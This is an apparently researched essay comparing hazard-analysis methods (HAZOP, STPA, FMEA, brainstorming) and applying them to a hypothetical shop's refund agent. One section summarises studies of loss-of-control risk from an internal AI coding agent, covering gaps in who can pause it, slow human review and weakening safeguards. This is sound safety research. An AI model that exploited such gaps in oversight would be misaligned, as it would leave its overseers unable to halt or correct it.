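ICI wanted a method that depended less on the people in the team, but according to the ministry's guidance half a century later, success still depends on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge. Stevens and Beall (2007), in *Making HAZOP the Method of Choice for Identification of Process Plant Hazards*, warn that a study can be far from comprehensive if it lacks rigour or independence from vested interests. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, holds the leader responsible for the quality of the review but adds that shortcomings in the organisation can also spoil it. If an AI company puts its product manager in charge of a HAZOP two days before launch, many deviations will probably be marked "not credible".

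### How complete HAZOP studies are

The few measurements of HAZOP's completeness suggest it is less exhaustive than its many cells make it look. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 69 descriptions of accidents and disturbances, 51 of them from seven Finnish process plants. They then judged which contributing factors each of four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified in a study of the whole plant.

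| Type of contributing factor | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

These figures combine all four methods, so HAZOP's own share could be higher or lower. They also rest on the researchers' judgement of what a team would have found, not on lists that teams wrote. Still, the order of the rows should worry an AI company, because much of what can go wrong with the shop's agent involves information, an overworked employee or a manager's decision, and very little involves equipment.

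Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports more encouraging results. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams study the same unit separately. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. But the consultancy sells this kind of work, and agreement between teams doesn't show that their findings are complete. Two teams with the same drawings and guide words can easily share the same gaps, and at the shop both would have missed the insult.

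An earlier dissertation by Suokas, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, also compared independent studies of the same object and found obvious omissions, which it attributed partly to the way people search. In practice, HAZOP works more like a rule of thumb than the algorithm it resembles, so people who follow the same steps can get different answers. The grid guarantees that somebody will say "refund order, part of" aloud, but someone in the room still has to think of the specific deviation, in this case two payments of $195.

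## STPA: asking how each control action could be unsafe

HAZOP can overlook a design that is dangerous even when everything works as intended. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team instead diagrams who controls what, from the managers down to the software. It then asks in which situations each command or decision would lead to a hazard.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built STPA on the premise that accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. The rental cars that disabled themselves on Washington's ferries are a fairly harmless example. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses a much worse one, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands.

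Operators were restarting the plant after a shutdown to replace the catalyst pellets in a reactor. They warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the pellets. It did react, and the reaction gave off gas. An automatic protection system then closed the exhaust, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat. They had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising. The reactor exploded, and the pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people working opposite.

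Tests had once shown that the pellets did not react with ethylbenzene, but their composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. The shop would make a similar mistake if it tested its agent once and then accepted every new model from its supplier.

At Moerdijk, the designers fitted too few temperature sensors and the managers did not train the operators for a restart. One could call these failures, though Leveson describes them as flaws in design and management. Under either description, a list of broken parts would leave out the protection system, just as it would leave out the rental cars.

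Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to something and gets feedback from it. The commands depend on the controller's process model, meaning its assumptions about what it controls. At Moerdijk, the operators assumed that the start-up was slow and the liquid was harmless, and adding heat was a reasonable decision given those assumptions.

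### Step 1: losses and hazards

The team begins by asking who has a stake in the system, what they value and which losses they would not accept. For the shop, the answers might be:

- **L1:** The shop loses money.
- **L2:** A customer loses money that the shop owes them.
- **L3:** A stranger obtains a customer's personal data.

Because customers count as stakeholders, L2 is on the list from the start, whereas the developers forgot about wrongly refused refunds when they answered an open question. The team then writes the hazards and notes in brackets which losses each can cause:

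- **H1:** The shop pays refunds that it does not owe [L1].
- **H2:** The shop withholds refunds that it owes [L2].
- **H3:** The shop shows a customer's records to somebody else [L3].
- **H4:** Refunds go out faster than anyone can notice and stop a mistake [L1].

These hazards mention the shop rather than the agent because the employee can also approve a refund that the shop does not owe. Leveson and Thomas tell teams to avoid the word "unsafe" when they write hazards, since no one could tell from "the shop makes unsafe payments" what to prevent.

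The team inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the shop must not pay refunds that it does not owe". It also writes a constraint for when prevention fails, such as "if the shop pays a refund that it does not owe, it must find out and limit the damage". Leveson and Thomas leave open how to meet the constraints at this stage, because a team that settles on one solution early may overlook a better one.

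### Step 2: the control structure

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. In table form, a small one for the shop looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Agent | Raise or lower its refund limit, switch it off or on | Monthly total of refunds paid |
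| Managers | Employee | Set how many requests to handle per hour | Length of the approval queue |
| Employee | Agent | Approve or reject refunds above the limit | The agent's summary of each case |
| Agent | Payment system | Order a refund | Confirmation of payment |

The agent also reads the order record, in which the warehouse notes the parcels that have come back.

The last column shows two problems. The managers never learn how many refunds the agent refused, and the employee judges the agent's requests by summaries the agent wrote. In an article published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Google engineers quote four conditions for controlling anything: a goal, a way to act, a model of the system and a way to observe it. The employee has a goal and can reject a request, but gets both their model of each case and their observations from the agent.

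Missing feedback is a common finding at Google too. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, says that most developers design commands thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on feedback. Control structures for Google systems typically have 10 to 15 boxes, but in one with only four, the team immediately noticed that a controller lacked information it needed to make decisions.

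Most of the elicitation happens in this step, because only the people who build and run the system can say how it really works. The organiser can ask each of them what they decide, what they look at first and how they would find out that they had been wrong. These questions are about the facts of the job and don't imply blame, so they may suit developers who are reluctant to criticise their own work, though none of these accounts tests this.

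### Step 3: unsafe control actions in four forms

The team then asks whether each control action could lead to a hazard in any of four ways: nobody takes it, somebody takes it, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders a refund | The shop owes a refund and the agent orders nothing [H2] | The agent orders a refund for an item that the customer kept [H1] | The agent orders a large refund before the employee has answered [H1] | Does not apply |
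| Employee approves a refund | The employee leaves a valid request unanswered [H2] | The employee approves a false claim [H1] | The employee approves a valid claim after the customer has given up [H2] | Does not apply |
| Managers raise the agent's limit | The limit stays low while requests pile up faster than one employee can read them [H1, H2] | The managers raise the limit although nobody checks refunds below it [H1, H4] | The managers raise the limit before the team has tested large orders [H1] | The higher limit stays in force after the staff who checked refunds have left [H1, H4] |
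| Managers switch the agent off | The agent keeps running while it pays false claims [H1, H4] | The managers switch it off when no staff are free to handle refunds [H2] | The managers switch it off days after the false claims began [H1, H4] | The managers switch it on again before anyone has fixed the fault [H1] |

Every entry specifies a situation, because few commands are unsafe in themselves. Switching the agent off is a safeguard, but it harms customers if no staff are available to issue their refunds. A team looking only for ways the agent could misbehave would have little reason to consider this. Developers can also turn each entry directly into a requirement, such as "the managers must not switch the agent off unless staff can take over its refunds".

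No cell refers to H3, the hazard of showing records to the wrong person, because the control structure leaves out the agent's replies to customers. The brackets make this gap easy to spot. The shop's HAZOP also left out the replies, but nothing in its grid pointed to the omission. However, checking the brackets works only for hazards from step 1. Nobody listed a loss that an insulting reply would cause, so the insult would go unnoticed here too.

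According to the Google engineers, an unsafe control action can take only these four forms. Even if they are right, the number of situations is unlimited. The split refund belongs in the same cell as the item the customer kept, but somebody has to think of it, as in a HAZOP.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action would happen, or why a safe one would not work. The Google engineers look for causes in four places. For the cell in which the shop owes a refund and the agent orders nothing, a similar search gives:

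1. The agent has the right information but decides wrongly, for example because it misreads the returns policy.
2. The agent's information is wrong, late or missing.
3. The agent orders the refund, but the order never reaches the payment system.
4. The payment system receives the order but does not pay, for example because the customer's card has expired.

In the last two cases, the agent gives the right command but the customer still gets nothing. A team that stopped at the table of unsafe control actions could miss them.

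Suppose the team follows up the second place. A customer sends back two jackets in one parcel. The warehouse scans parcels, not items, because it only needs to know how many boxes to unpack, so the order record shows one return. The agent refunds one jacket and tells the customer that the other never arrived. The managers' report lists only the refunds the agent paid, so they never see the refusal, and the same thing happens to every customer who returns several items in one parcel. The scanner, the record and the agent all worked as designed. The shop could scan items, send disputed refusals to the employee and add refusals to the managers' report.

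The other worked scenario is organisational and starts from the limit that stays high for too long. In November, the managers sensibly raise the agent's limit from $200 to $500 to get through the Christmas rush, and hire two temporary workers to check a sample of the refunds. The workers leave in January, but the limit stays at $500 because lowering it is nobody's job. The managers' only feedback is the monthly total of refunds, which falls in January because sales do, so all seems well. The agent goes on paying up to $500 with no one checking. An expiry date on the higher limit would help, and so would a monthly count of the refunds that no human has seen.

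The shop could stay in this state for months before a fraudster noticed. An outage at Google in 2021 shows how much time there can be to intervene. A program automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. It received a falsely low usage figure for a critical service and, as designed, calculated a much smaller quota. It waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could object, but nobody received a message about it, and the cut caused a significant outage. The article describes the analysis in hindsight, which makes the missing message look more obvious than it probably was.

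### STPA on AI systems

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed application of STPA to an AI company so far. The researchers combined STPA with two related methods to study a coding agent that a generic AI company uses internally. They based their description of the company on safety frameworks, system cards, laws and other public material. They were concerned that humans might become unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

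Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) examines a description of how an organisation intends to run something. The analyst checks whether each control action has someone responsible for it and whether that person gets the feedback they need. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps in the published descriptions. For example, the documents state that the company can pause or restrict a model, but not who decides. They name an executive who can allow a model's temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to narrow its use. Companies may have filled some of these gaps without saying so publicly.

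The STPA analysis covered three controllers (the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent) and seven control actions. One unsafe control action is that the safety staff stop the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The staff may know what to do but have to wait for a slow approval procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches them, so a more accurate monitor might not solve the problem. The public sources that give a figure put human review at about 30 minutes after an interaction ends.

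The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is a way of studying how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident even when no control fails. Here, the main result was a gradual drift of safeguards. Over months, exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure for productivity, so the safeguards weaken together. FRAM is meant for observing real work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents, so they could not tell whether any company is drifting this way.

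They warn that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios, which proved far too detailed to be useful, and a separate instance to group them into about 30 general types. The researchers note that using models this way can skew which scenarios get attention and does not guarantee coverage.

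Carlucci and colleagues conclude that testing the model alone would not have revealed these problems. That seems right, since a test of the agent can't show that nobody is responsible for restricting it. But the researchers didn't run a brainstorm for comparison, and an experienced safety manager might have named slow approvals in answer to an open question.

In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon followed Leveson and Thomas's handbook to apply STPA to a wider range of systems: a linear regression, a reinforcement-learning system and a text-to-image model, with uses in medicine and creative work. They then wrote PHASE, a guideline that adapts STPA to AI. Carlucci and colleagues, by contrast, could apply the standard procedure almost unchanged, perhaps because they treated the agent as a single component of a company and did not look inside it.

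In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) extended the control structure to a model's data, training and layers. They tried this version, DeepSTPA, on an automatic emergency brake. They also observed that it was unclear how effective the many adapted versions of STPA were. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to help analysts think of AI-related causes at each point of a control loop. The prompts cover a simple loop with one controller, not several agents working together or a system that changes its own training. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius used STPA to make explicit several causes of harm that a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) had not spelled out.

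### What it costs

The figure supporters quote most comes from *STPA at Google*, a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of a pilot on the reliability of one of Google's services. Mylius reports that two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took five person-months, compared with 48 person-hours for the shop's HAZOP, though Google's systems are vastly larger. Avoiding four major incidents could easily justify that effort. However, the judgement that they would probably have been prevented was made in hindsight, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

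Google's engineers later wrote that an analysis takes "engineer-weeks" and that they had found hundreds of scenarios this way. Some versions take much less work. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a set of conference slides, describes an analysis of a company's training programme on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total. The presenters called the result accurate but not exhaustive.

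The method also takes time to learn. Holthaus reports that two days were too few to teach people to draw a useful control structure, mainly because they struggled to choose the right level of detail. When Google offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, only about half of the people who registered came, and most of those who came did not go on to analyse their own systems. A small company like the shop would probably have to hire a facilitator for its first analysis.

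Leveson and Thomas's handbook claims that STPA has turned out to be much cheaper than traditional methods. Leveson's 2026 article is more cautious about HAZOP, saying that researchers still need to compare its cost with STPA's.

### Objections and replies

Many developers would say that STPA is too slow for a product that changes every week. Mylius replies that a team can start with the worst loss, pursue only the unsafe control actions that lead to it, and reuse most of the control structure later. This suits the shop, whose managers, employee and payment system stay the same when the supplier changes the model. It saves less time on the first analysis, because even a narrow one needs a detailed control structure. A company that reorganises its teams every few months would also have to redraw its control structure often.

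The results also depend on the analyst, as Carlucci and colleagues warn. They reply that the method puts each judgement on paper, where somebody else can challenge it. A reviewer can dispute an arrow in the diagram but will find it harder to notice a missing one. The shop could have two people draw the control structure separately and then discuss the differences. This would take a few hours and might reveal that the managers and the developers disagree about who can switch off the agent.

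A third complaint is that STPA produces a long list without showing which items matter. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because they had no data on how often things go wrong or how bad the consequences are, and made-up numbers would have looked more precise than they were. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the losses and giving each item the rank of the loss it leads to. This would not separate the shop's items well, because 10 of the 14 unsafe control actions can cost the shop money. It also doesn't account for likelihood. The team will therefore need to rate the items separately afterwards, as it would with any other method.

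The most serious weakness of the AI studies is that nobody has checked their results against real events. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that their hazards occur in practice, and Mylius analysed a hypothetical deployment. A hazard should be taken seriously before it causes an accident, since the purpose of listing hazards is to prevent accidents. But AI companies have records of incidents and near misses that outsiders don't. A company could give analysts the design of a system as it stood before a known incident, keep the incident secret and see whether their scenarios include it. Researchers have already tested STPA this way in other industries.

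## Which methods find more hazards, and which find different ones

Few researchers have managed the demanding test of hiding a known accident from analysts to see whether they identify it. Most comparisons instead apply two methods to the same system, count the items each method produces, and check which items appear on both lists. The systems include hospital clinics, car brakes and military equipment, but no AI product.

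### Brainstorming against a four-question checklist

The clearest comparison of an open search with a structured one is *Unstructured brainstorming is not enough* (Kobo-Greenhut et al., 2019), which covers 22 processes at an Israeli hospital, 10 medical and 12 administrative. Teams brainstormed the hazards of each process, and the researchers compared the results with those from a checklist of four questions applied to every step. The questions come from verification and validation, the engineering practice of checking that something meets its specification and serves its purpose. A separate team judged which hazards were reasonable.

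| Processes | Brainstorming found (95% interval) | Checklist found (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 44% (35% to 54%) | 99% (96% to nearly 100%) |
| Medical | 31% (22% to 41%) | 99% (96% to nearly 100%) |

The checklist found 2.2 times as many administrative hazards as brainstorming did and 3.2 times as many medical ones, differences too large to be due to chance.

The 99% is harder to interpret because nobody has a list of every hazard in a hospital. The researchers seem to have pooled the hazards that either method produced and the validation team accepted. If so, a hazard that both methods missed would not lower either method's percentage, and only about 1% of the pool would be hazards that brainstorming found and the checklist missed.

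Suppose the shop ran the same comparison on its agent. Brainstorming finds 22 hazards and a checklist finds 50, with 21 in common, for a pool of 51. The checklist has found 98% of the pool and brainstorming 43%. Over the next few years, the shop discovers 49 hazards that were on neither list, which brings the total to 100. The checklist had therefore found only 50% of the hazards and brainstorming 22%. The checklist still found more than twice as many, so the hospital study can be right about which method is better and still make the checklist look far more complete than it is.

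Other features of the comparison may have exaggerated the checklist's lead. A person who answers four questions at each step may record a delay at step three and another at step four, where a brainstormer would list "delays" once. The checklist also takes people through the process one step at a time, which might help regardless of the questions asked. Kobo-Greenhut and colleagues were also testing their own method, which they introduced in the same article. Even so, the brainstormers missed more than half of the hazards that the validation team accepted, and counting one hazard as several seems unlikely to account for a gap that large.

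### Who decides what the full set is

A method's score depends on which hazards are counted as the full set. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, reports that in work by Suokas, HAZOP found 89% of the hazards when only the kinds it is designed to look for were counted, and 71% when accident reports were the standard. Accident reports are the more independent standard, although they omit hazards that never caused an accident.

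Pooling lists also causes a problem if nobody removes the duplicates. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each, on a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision warning system. The researchers rotated the methods so that each was used on all three systems. For each method, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to write software safety requirements, such as "the controller must not open the doors while the train is moving".

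| Method | Average share of all requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first of these shares "recall", which usually means the proportion of real items found. But the three shares add up to 100%, so they probably added the three lists together without merging duplicates. If so, three identical lists would have scored 33% each, and the 44% means that STPA's lists were about 1.4 times as long as FMEA's. It doesn't measure how many requirements any method missed.

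STPA also took longer, and it produced only about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The share of types is a better guide to variety, and by that measure STPA was only slightly ahead of FMEA. The differences in the number of requirements are statistically significant, but they come from three lists per method, all written by students with little experience of safety analysis.

### Two structured methods on one system

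Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, directly measured the overlap between the hazards found by SWIFT and those found by a healthcare version of FMEA. They studied a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each method had its own team of three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. The same facilitators led both workshops on the same day, using the same diagram of the clinics' tasks. SWIFT took two hours, and FMEA took five and a half, excluding lunch.

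| List | Risks | Full match on the other list | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 61 | 17 | 11 | 33 |
| FMEA | 72 | 16 | 14 | 42 |

If a partial match counts as half, the overlap is about 21%. Two researchers did the matching and at first agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They then added a category for partial matches and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. Stricter or looser judges could have produced a noticeably different overlap.

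The lists also differed on the most serious risks. The FMEA team gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The SWIFT list partly covered five of these and omitted the other seven, including the risk that staff record the wrong dose. Two of the three risks that the SWIFT team chose as most important were on the FMEA list with lower ratings.

FMEA found more risks, but SWIFT found them faster, at about six per person-hour of the participants' time, compared with fewer than three for FMEA. However, the FMEA team spent part of its time rating each risk, and the SWIFT team might have slowed down if it had continued all day. The study doesn't show which method would find more risks in equal time.

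Potts and colleagues also had records of earlier safety work at the service, including incident investigations, staff interviews and governance board minutes. This work had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a central danger. Both workshops largely missed it because the task diagram covered only what the service controlled. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left this off the final list because it did not fit the procedure. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood.

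The shared diagram made the comparison fairer but also made both methods prone to miss the same risks. Potts and colleagues estimated from the overlap between the lists that the service had about 190 risks in all. If so, the two lists together cover about 58% of them. The estimate assumes, among other things, that the teams searched independently. If the shared diagram led both teams to the same risks, the true total is probably higher.

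*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) tests both methods on a system that warns a driver of an obstacle and then brakes if the driver does not react. One researcher had already applied STPA. Another applied FMEA without seeing the STPA results, using the same documents and roughly the same amount of time. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, for a total of 30 distinct hazards.

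The paper reports that STPA and FMEA found 13 hazards in common, but its list of matches includes only 11 STPA hazards, because two of them were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. The overlap is therefore 37% when counted in STPA hazards and 43% when counted in FMEA hazards.

Supporters of STPA expect it to be particularly good at finding software problems and unsafe interactions between components. Of the 11 hazards that only STPA found, eight involved software and two involved interactions. Of the eight that only FMEA found, five involved software and none involved interactions. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but some of the individual hazards suggest one. Only the STPA list included braking unnecessarily, perhaps because STPA involves checking when giving a command would be unsafe. Only the FMEA list included an attacker impersonating a sensor or a failure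 to switch from automatic to manual braking. The latter tied for the highest risk score in the FMEA.

These last two hazards count against a claim in Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) cite this claim in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* and note that the handbook gives no references for it. A better analyst might have thought of the attacker while using STPA, but the same could be said of any hazard that FMEA missed.

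Heikkilä and colleagues compared STPA with HAZOP on a planned container terminal where driverless carriers would share the roads with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers applied STPA and two applied HAZOP, in similar amounts of time. The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, many of them about commands that come late or in the wrong order, which both methods prompt analysts to consider. STPA helped more with missing feedback and with harm from a system that works as designed. The HAZOP team could invent guide words for autonomous machines but did not think of any useful ones. The researchers judged the similarity by impression, without counting scenarios, and the two teams had exchanged some ideas while agreeing on which parts of the terminal to study.

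Other methods seem to differ more clearly in what they find. Sulaman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Stålhane and Sindre (2007) compared FMEA with misuse cases, which describe how people might use a system in harmful ways. Misuse cases worked better for failures that involved users, and FMEA for failures inside the system. At the shop, this would favour using role-playing to find refund fraud and a component-by-component search to find faults in the order database.

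### Tests against real accidents

A long list can still omit the hazard that eventually hurts someone, so some researchers have checked lists against accidents. The best-known claim concerns a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation for the electricity industry. In a chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson writes that EPRI had experts apply STPA and traditional techniques, including fault trees, event trees, HAZOP and FMEA, to the design of a real nuclear plant. An accident had already happened with that design, but the analysts did not know about it, and according to Leveson only STPA found a scenario for it.

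*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides about STPA, also mentions a blind EPRI study, on a system that injects coolant at high pressure. But the claim about the result comes from STPA's inventor, who cites no report for it in the chapter. The claim may well be true, and keeping the accident secret was good practice, but one accident is a very small sample. If seven equally good methods each had a one-in-seven chance of finding it, exactly one would succeed about 40% of the time, and STPA alone would succeed about 6% of the time. The result therefore favours STPA but isn't conclusive.

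The same chapter describes a blood gas analyser that its maker had to recall. The original FMEA had taken a team a year and produced 75 hazardous scenarios, none of which led to the problem behind the recall. Balgos (2012), in a master's thesis at Leveson's university, applied STPA in two weeks, working alone, and found 175 scenarios, nine of which led to the behaviour involved in the recall. Leveson says that the EPRI analysts did not know about their accident, but does not say that Balgos was unaware of the recall.

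Leveson considers Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it started up and generated 436 actions. The team did not notice that a valve supplying seal gas had to close when another unit shut down, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Qualified STPA analysts then studied the same system using the information available before start-up, without knowing about the fire. They identified the fire's causes with less than half the people and time the HAZOP team had, and with less knowledge of the plant.

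The design of this test favours STPA. If the HAZOP team had noticed the problem with the valve, engineers would probably have fixed it and prevented the fire. An accident that happens after a HAZOP is therefore quite likely to be one that the HAZOP missed, so HAZOP starts with a failure and STPA can only equal or beat it. The blood gas analyser test is biased against FMEA in the same way. A fairer test would have new teams apply both methods to a system with a known accident, as EPRI reportedly did, or would also include accidents that happened after an STPA.

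Both sides have reasonable complaints about the evidence. Leveson says that published comparisons often compare expert HAZOP teams with people who are new to STPA and apply it badly. Sulaman and colleagues object that the earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA came from people who had helped develop STPA. STPA has some independent support, but for a narrower claim than the handbook's. A document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says independent research has shown that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes.

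### Two teams with the same method

Potts and colleagues describe a study by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied FMEA to the same patient care process. The groups mapped the process similarly but had few risks in common, and they often rated the severity of those shared risks differently. The differences between the SWIFT and FMEA lists at the warfarin service could therefore be due as much to the people as to the methods.

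Caseley and colleagues studied two contractors that the British Ministry of Defence was paying to develop competing designs for the same piece of vehicle-mounted equipment. Both had to follow the same safety standard and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. One contractor recorded 344 hours and the other 350 on three tasks that included listing the hazards. Independent safety auditors compared their lists halfway through this phase of the project and again at the end.

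| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with optional features | 46 | 40 | 22 | 34% |
| Midpoint, without them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 39% |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 76% |

The final overlap is close to the 80% that Process Improvement Institute reports for pairs of HAZOP teams. Caseley and colleagues think the lists may have converged because the work matured. But a different auditor made the second comparison, without seeing the results of the first, and may have counted matches more generously. For example, one contractor had listed "human error" where the other had listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, which an auditor could count as three matches, one match or none.

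Some of the omissions were basic. One contractor had not listed inadequate ventilation, and the other had not listed excessive vibration. These were full-time safety engineers with experience on other projects, so a team of AI developers should expect to miss some obvious hazards too.

The contractors also disagreed about severity. Of the 35 hazards on both final lists, they rated 23 the same and seven one level apart. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other chose "catastrophic". Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. Still, a company that deals only with the hazards its own team rates as severe may ignore some that another team would consider among the most severe.

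### What the comparisons have in common

For the hospital, the overlap figures below assume that the pool was the merged list.

| Source | System | Methods or teams | Number found | Overlap | Checked against real events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobo-Greenhut and colleagues | 22 hospital processes | Brainstorming; checklist | 31% to 44%; 99% of the pool | 30% to 43% | No |
| Potts and colleagues | Warfarin clinics | SWIFT; FMEA | 61; 72 | 21% | Yes, with earlier safety work |
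| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | Train doors, car brakes, aircraft warning | STPA; FMEA; fault trees | 44%; 33%; 23% of requirements | Not measured | No |
| Sulaman and colleagues | Car collision avoidance | STPA; FMEA | 22; 21 | 37% to 43% | No |
| Heikkilä and colleagues | Container terminal | STPA; HAZOP | Not counted | "Mostly similar" | No |
| *An STPA Primer*, on EPRI | Nuclear plant | STPA; several older methods | Not given | Not given | Yes, one accident |
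| *An STPA Primer*, on Balgos | Blood gas analyser | STPA; FMEA | 175; 75 | Not given | Yes, one recall |
| Leveson, on Jamal and colleagues | Fertiliser plant | STPA; HAZOP | 436 actions from HAZOP | Not given | Yes, one fire |
| Caseley and colleagues | Military equipment | Two contractors, similar methods | 40; 41 | 76% | No |

Switching from brainstorming to a step-by-step search changed the number of hazards found more than most switches between structured methods did. The hospital checklist found two to three times as many hazards as brainstorming. FMEA found only about 1.2 times as many as SWIFT and took nearly three times as long, and STPA and FMEA practically tied on the collision-avoidance system. The exception is the blood gas analyser, where STPA produced more than twice as many scenarios, but the two analyses had different purposes and were done years apart in different organisations.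 Several studies weaken the case for any particular structured method, but the evidence for replacing open-ended questions with a structured method comes mainly from one hospital study.

Two hazard lists for the same system usually had less than half of their hazards in common. In nearly all of these studies, a different team used each method, so the differences could come from the teams rather than the methods. In the first comparison of the contractors, teams using much the same methods had an overlap of 34%.

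The shop could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people with four teams, two using HAZOP and two using STPA. If the two HAZOP teams shared 70% of their hazards with each other but only 35% with the STPA teams, the method would matter a great deal. If the HAZOP teams shared 40% with each other and 35% with the STPA teams, most of the difference would come from the people. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had three groups per method, but groups using the same method worked on different systems, so their experiment can't separate the two effects either.

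It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. The brakes, valves and clinics had fairly settled functions that the analysts could diagram. A general-purpose model lacks such functions, so a method that relies on searching a diagram thoroughly could lose much of its advantage.

Most of the analysts also had little reason to protect the product. The students and researchers had not built the systems they studied, and the hospital staff were examining their own work but did not hope to sell it. Only the military contractors were in a position like an AI company's, and they knew that a competitor was analysing the same requirement and that auditors would read both lists. An AI developer has less reason to be thorough if no competitor is doing the same analysis and no auditor will read the results.

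None of these studies tested a pre-mortem or compared an open question with HAZOP or STPA. The hospital's four-question checklist takes much less work than either method, so its success doesn't show that a full HAZOP or STPA would be worth the extra hours for an AI company.

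## Experiments in which teams list the risks of an AI product

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) comes closest to testing whether structure helps people find the risks of an AI product. The comparisons on brakes, clinics and chemical plants do not show whether it does. In the study's ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Six workshops dealt with a chatbot for companionship and emotional support, and four with a system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants.

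Govers and colleagues recruited employees, researchers and students in Cambridge, Oxford and London. Each team had four to seven members, at least two with a background in computer science. The researchers asked the participants, who had not built either product, to imagine that they worked for the developer. A real product team would know more about the system and have more reason to defend it.

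### The Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping and a blank page

In the Futures Wheel, a team writes a trend in the middle of a page and asks what happens next. It writes the answers in a ring around the trend, asks the same question about each answer to get a second ring, and repeats this for a third. For the shop, the trend could be that online shops leave refunds to AI agents. Shops then lay off their refund clerks, so nobody is left to recognise an odd claim, and a trick that works once keeps working for months. Unlike a pre-mortem, the method starts from the product's success.

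An answer goes on the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. This keeps out irrelevant ideas, but it also lets one sceptic block a hazard that only one person has thought of. De Jong's ban on criticism is meant to prevent this.

In Empathy Mapping, a team chooses a person the product affects and works through what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Each team did this for two people, one they could easily relate to and one they couldn't. The shop might choose a customer who writes poor English and is owed $60. She hears from the agent that her parcel never arrived, thinks she must have filled in the form wrongly, and gives up.

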